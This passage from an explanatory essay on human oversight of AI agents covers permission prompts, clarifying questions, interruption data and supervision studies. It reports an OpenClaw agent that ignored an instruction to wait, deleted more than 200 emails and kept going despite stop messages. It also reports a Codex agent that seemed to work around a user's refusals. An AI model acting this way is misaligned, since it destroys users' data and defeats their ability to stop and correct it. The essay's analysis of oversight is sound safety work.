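All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in pointing out faults. People who answered questions also felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was about the same.

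If a request for changes counts as a denial, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, while the criterion (c) rose from about zero to 0.38. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept recommendations, good or bad, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

Some of that willingness was justified. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it had to guess people's preferences, and participants asked for changes to suit those preferences in 19% of cases, compared with 11% when it did ask. Some of them probably rejected a faulty recommendation because they disliked it, without noticing the fault. The rise from 39% to 52% may therefore overstate how much the questions weakened people's checking.

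A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence of a problem. Participants accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of the time when it was in the part no question had covered. They pointed out the fault 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. People may have considered a topic settled once they had discussed it, or a paragraph that matched their choice may have looked right at a glance. Zheng and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

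It's also unclear whether the questions saved effort overall, because the recorded review time excludes the time spent answering them. Participants didn't seem to mind answering, though, and only 17% agreed that it took extra effort.

The assistant only made recommendations, and the results didn't affect participants, so applying the finding to agents is an inference. But a developer who has just chosen "the 9 merged branches" might well pay less attention to where the agent deletes them. After the developer answers, the agent could show the exact list of branches and their locations next to the original instruction. This adds another message to read, so it makes most sense for actions the developer can't undo.

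### Bad questions and leading options

A question interrupts the user just as a permission prompt does, and a thoughtful answer probably takes longer than a click, so the expected loss from acting without asking must again be weighed against the interruption. Pu and colleagues also note that work stops while the agent waits for an answer, and that too many questions can reduce the user's confidence in the agent.

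The most common flaw in the study was poor question quality, mainly because agents asked several things at once. The study's judging model flagged quality problems in 97% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions. A user who replies "yes, the merged ones" to a message containing three questions may leave two of them unanswered, and the agent may go back to guessing.

Options can also mislead. The developer might have meant branches that belonged to people who have left the team, which neither option covers. An "other" option with room for a short reply would help, but only if the developer notices that both listed options are wrong. Many users may choose whatever the agent lists first or recommends. An open question such as "Which branches do you mean?" avoids steering the answer, but it takes more effort to answer and doesn't reveal that five branches contain unmerged work.

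A careless answer to an agent's question can also do more damage than a careless click on a permission prompt, because it may shape everything the agent does afterwards. If the developer picks "all 14" without reading the rest of the line, the agent has an explicit instruction to delete the unmerged work. An automated reviewer that checks for the user's consent would probably accept that answer and allow the deletion.

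## Watching, interrupting and refusing a running agent

If the developer has picked "all 14" and the automated reviewer has allowed the deletion, no further prompt will appear. The agent will then delete the five branches with unmerged work unless the developer notices and stops it.

First, the developer has to recognise when a step needs their judgement. A deletion scrolls past just like the searches before it. Chen and colleagues found that still having the controls didn't help people who missed the moment to use them.

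The person also needs time to react, because a running agent carries on while they think. If the agent deletes one branch every two seconds and the developer takes ten seconds to react, five branches are gone. If it deletes all 14 with a single command, the developer has no time to react.

The developer then needs a working stop control within reach. Finally, the agent has to respect the decision to stop by not resuming the deletion in another form two minutes later.

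### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each of an agent's actions and instead step in when something needs their attention. The Decoder was less impressed by the second change, writing in a heading of *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

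Anthropic's reading is plausible, but the same figures could appear if oversight had weakened. Someone who approves actions manually can stop the agent by denying a request, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Suppose each turn contains five prompts and the user denies 7% of them, in line with the 93% acceptance rate Anthropic reported in March. They would then deny at least one request in about 30% of turns (1 − 0.93⁵). If they switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9% of turns, their interruption rate would rise, but they would step in far less often overall.

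The rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. We don't know whether experienced users' turns are twice as long as beginners' turns, but if they are, the experienced users' 9% per turn is a slightly lower rate per minute than the beginners' 5%.

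Interruptions also don't show that users stopped the dangerous actions. Users most often interrupt to supply missing context or corrections, which has little to do with preventing harm. If users interrupted 9% of turns without regard to danger, they would stop at most 9% of dangerous actions, and fewer in practice because some interruptions would come too late. That is below even the 13.6% of planted commands that Anthropic's testers denied when directly prompted to approve or deny them. Experienced users may well do better than chance, but the usage data can't show whether they do.

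By contrast, Anthropic's own engineers stepped in less often over time, from an average of 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so the drop doesn't show that the engineers were paying less attention.

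The comparison between new and experienced users is also skewed because people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users changing the default setting, which was then manual approval, to suit their preferences. The default is now auto mode, so someone who lets actions run may never have chosen to.

### When people step in

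Usage logs show that someone interrupted, but usually not why. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they worked with an agent in a web browser. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own. They could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. The resulting collection, CowCorpus, contains 400 task records with 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people. (Those totals would mean that people took 35% of the actions, but the paper's averages per task suggest less than 20%, so the true amount of intervention is unclear.)

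People stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or couldn't operate a drop-down menu. Sometimes they stepped in because their own instruction had left out a preference. Participants who asked for toothpaste, for example, realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. Some people stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, especially when a mistake would have been permanent and they had seen the agent make mistakes before.

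The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group the participants by how often and how late they intervened, how much of the work they did themselves, and whether they gave control back to the agent.

| Pattern | Interventions | Timing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Very rare | – | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Rare | Late | The person usually kept control |
| Hands-on | Frequent | Fairly late | Person and agent alternated |
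| Collaborative | Selective | Earlier | The person handed control back |

The four groups are better read as useful descriptions than as natural types of user, because the researchers chose the number of groups and studied only 20 people. The groups do show that users with the same interruption rate can have very different habits. A takeover user and a collaborative user might each intervene once in a task, but the takeover user gives up on the agent near the end, while the collaborative user corrects it early and lets it continue.

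An agent that could predict when its user would step in could pause for them. Huq and colleagues trained two models to make this prediction, which raised their accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, to 85.3% and 81.7%. A program that always predicts "no intervention" would also be right 85.3% of the time, because people intervened at only about 37 of the 251 steps in the test. The published scores imply that the better model predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

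Sixteen participants nevertheless rated the agent that used these predictions 36.8% higher on average, on questions about effort, control and speed, than people had rated the earlier version. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier version, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

Even a model that perfectly predicted when users intervene would be a limited safeguard, because users don't always intervene when they should. If they regularly overlook a pre-ticked box that shares their data, the model will predict that they don't want the agent to pause there.

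### What supervisors overlook

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used imitation shopping, video and social media sites containing 16 manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks by themselves and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses the same on-screen interface as people do, on eight others. When supervising, they watched recordings of Operator, and the researchers counted letting the video play as approval and skipping ahead as disagreement.

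People avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which its table doesn't support.) But Operator had avoided 11 of the designs in an earlier test with no supervisor, so much of the improvement may be due to the agent. It had paused to ask for confirmation on the other five, and the outcome depended most on the person in those cases.

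| Manipulative design | Avoided alone | Avoided as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant details disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. Still, the pattern suggests that a pause at the right place can help, but that many people will anyway approve something they'd probably reject if they understood it.

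Some of the improvement came from caution. Supervisors often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't noticed, but outside a study it would also leave them without what they wanted to buy. Every site contained a manipulative design, so the experiment couldn't measure how often supervisors would have abandoned a harmless task.

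Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." When the researchers asked afterwards about manipulative designs, participants said they hadn't noticed any in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. The gap is small, but we might have expected supervisors to notice more, since they only had to watch.

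The display may have been partly responsible. It put the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Supervisors have less attention left for the small print when they are also trying to work out the agent's reasons, such as whether it picked a bin bag because it was the cheapest.

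The supervisors watched recordings, so they never had to take over from a live agent, and none of their own money was at stake. The study therefore provides evidence about what people notice, but little about whether they could have stopped the agent in time.

### Taking part in each step

An agent can also stop after every meaningful change, so that the person takes part in the work. A team mainly from the University of Southern California, with one member at Microsoft, tested this with Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*). Pista pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and the user can ask about the step or correct it before the agent continues.

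All eight people who tried an early version of Pista found it useful to correct a single step, but five were reluctant to do so because they couldn't predict what would change further down the spreadsheet. The researchers therefore made Pista keep the original sequence of steps whenever a correction affected later ones, so users could compare the two results and go back.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and one with a version that made all the changes at once and summarised them at the end.

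| | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Depth of people's explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |

(The last row counts the relevant points people made when they explained what the agent had done.)

People clearly understood the work better when they took part, and Sabouri and colleagues report that difference as statistically significant. They don't report the difference in problems found as significant, and the tool itself flagged some of those problems. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

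The paper goes further, concluding that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. This conclusion rests on participants' own accounts, such as one person's description of a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. The participants may be right, but people are not always good judges of what they would have overlooked. A stronger test would plant the same errors in both versions and count how many of them people found in each.

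Pausing at each step also made people trust the agent more. One participant said they felt less need to check thoroughly as a result, and saw this as an advantage. Checking less would be an advantage if the agent were reliable, but people were completing only about half of the requirements with it.

### What developers weigh, and what a deadline changes

Nobody in that study had a deadline at work. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Their answers show what people consider when they do look at a request.

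| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow an action that only reads | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow an action in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow the deletion of files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
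| Would never allow access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never allow full administrator rights | 56.1% |

These criteria are sensible, and most are quick to apply. Judging whether an action fits the task takes longer, because the person has to remember the task and work out what the action is for.

The same people oversee agents in several ways. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end and 50.5% set limits beforehand. Another 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

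How closely developers watch an agent depends on the situation. Seventy per cent pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 32% pay less once an agent has proved reliable. Time pressure can also reduce scrutiny. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." That developer tests the result and ships it if it works. Another often approves requests without much thought when in a rush.

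In the earlier rule for when to ask, a deadline raises c, the burden of an interruption, but doesn't reduce L, the possible loss. It may even increase L, because there is less time to repair the damage. A test before delivery makes up for some of the missing review, but it probably won't show that the agent also deleted a colleague's branch.

All of this is self-reported by volunteers, many of whom had an interest in the topic. Seventy per cent also said they look closely at permissions. But Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so either these respondents are unusually careful or people overestimate how closely they look.

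### Refusing an action or an approach

One interviewee, a developer debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, looked at the requests and refused several. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a refusal may have found an acceptable alternative rather than bypassed the refusal. A user would usually want it to find an alternative, but the developer couldn't tell which had happened.

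When a user clicks "deny", the agent doesn't learn what the user objects to. A user who won't let an agent read a password file might object only to it reading that file, but more likely doesn't want it to use the password at all. The harness blocks only the one tool call either way. To respect the broader objection, the agent would also need to drop every plan that depends on the password.

The inbox agent could face the same ambiguity when its user refuses to let it delete 412 messages:

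| What the user means | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| "This list is wrong" | Remove the receipts and propose a shorter list |
| "Don't delete mail" | Archive or label messages |
| "Don't remove anything from my inbox" | Label messages where they are |
| "Stop, I need to think" | Nothing until the user replies |

If the user can only press "deny", the agent has to guess which of these the user meant. If it guesses the first and proposes 374 messages, a user who meant the third gets another prompt about something they thought they had settled. If it guesses the last, a user who wanted a small correction comes back an hour later to find nothing done.

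A useful refusal would therefore carry a little more information:

- the action or result the user is refusing
- how far the refusal reaches, such as this list, this task or all future tasks
- the reason, if the user wants to give one
- whether the agent should look for another way or wait

Requiring people to fill in a form to refuse an action would make refusing much slower than allowing, which would push them towards "allow". Two or three buttons could cover most cases, such as "Not this one", "Not by any route" and "Stop and wait", with an optional line of text. The narrowest, "Not this one", is probably a poor default for actions that can't be undone, because a user who clicks in haste would leave the agent free to try another action with the same result.

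The harness also has to enforce the wider refusals. If it only passes "don't remove anything from my inbox" to the agent as text, the agent may misread it or lose track of it. The harness could instead block the tools for deleting and archiving until the task ends. That works when the tools are clearly labelled. But a general-purpose tool such as a shell can produce the same result in many ways, and software that tries to recognise them all will make mistakes. As a fallback, the harness could show the user any later action that might have the refused result, with a note such as "You refused to delete these messages ten minutes ago."

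A broad refusal can also stop useful work. If a developer rules out all changes to a configuration file, the agent may be unable to complete the task. It should then report this and return the decision to the user, explaining what the refusal prevents. These suggestions go beyond the interviews, which identify the problem but don't test a solution.

### A written request and an enforced pause

An agent may disobey an instruction that exists only as text. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," as quoted in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent began deleting her email anyway. Her posts on X on 23 February 2026 are the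 best account of what happened.

The agent deleted more than 200 messages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of its user, a Meta AI director, ordering it by instant message to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in the post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, and she had to run to the computer, a Mac mini.

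Yue recognised that the situation needed her judgement and tried to act, so this wasn't a failure of attention. The control within her reach didn't work, and the messages were gone by the time she got to one that did.

The researcher called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and she then trusted it with her real one. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. If so, the condensed version may have left out her instruction to wait. Nobody has independently confirmed her explanation.

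Whatever the cause, both of her safeguards were messages to the model:

| | Written to the agent | Enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" | The harness holds each deletion until the user allows it |
| Stopping | A chat message that says "stop" | A control that ends the run and cancels waiting actions |
| How it can fail | The model loses, misreads or disregards the text | The harness misclassifies an action, or the user approves without reading |

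A written request works only while it stays in the model's context and the model follows it. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were evidence only that the model would usually comply in short sessions. If compaction caused the failure, a larger job increased both the risk and the number of messages Yue could lose.

An enforced pause relies on the user's attention rather than the model's memory. Two hundred separate prompts would probably have worn Yue down, so a single prompt listing the messages would have been better. Since she had asked only for suggestions, the harness could also have withheld the deletion tool until she had seen them.

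The harness should also enforce the stop control, rather than leaving it to the model. A chat message may reach the model only after it has finished what it is doing, and the model then has to decide how to interpret it. A button on Yue's phone that made the harness stop running tool calls would have worked without any decision by the model, although it couldn't have restored the messages already deleted.

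Afterwards the agent apologised and promised not to do it again. That promise was also text in a conversation, so it would protect her inbox no better than her original instruction had.
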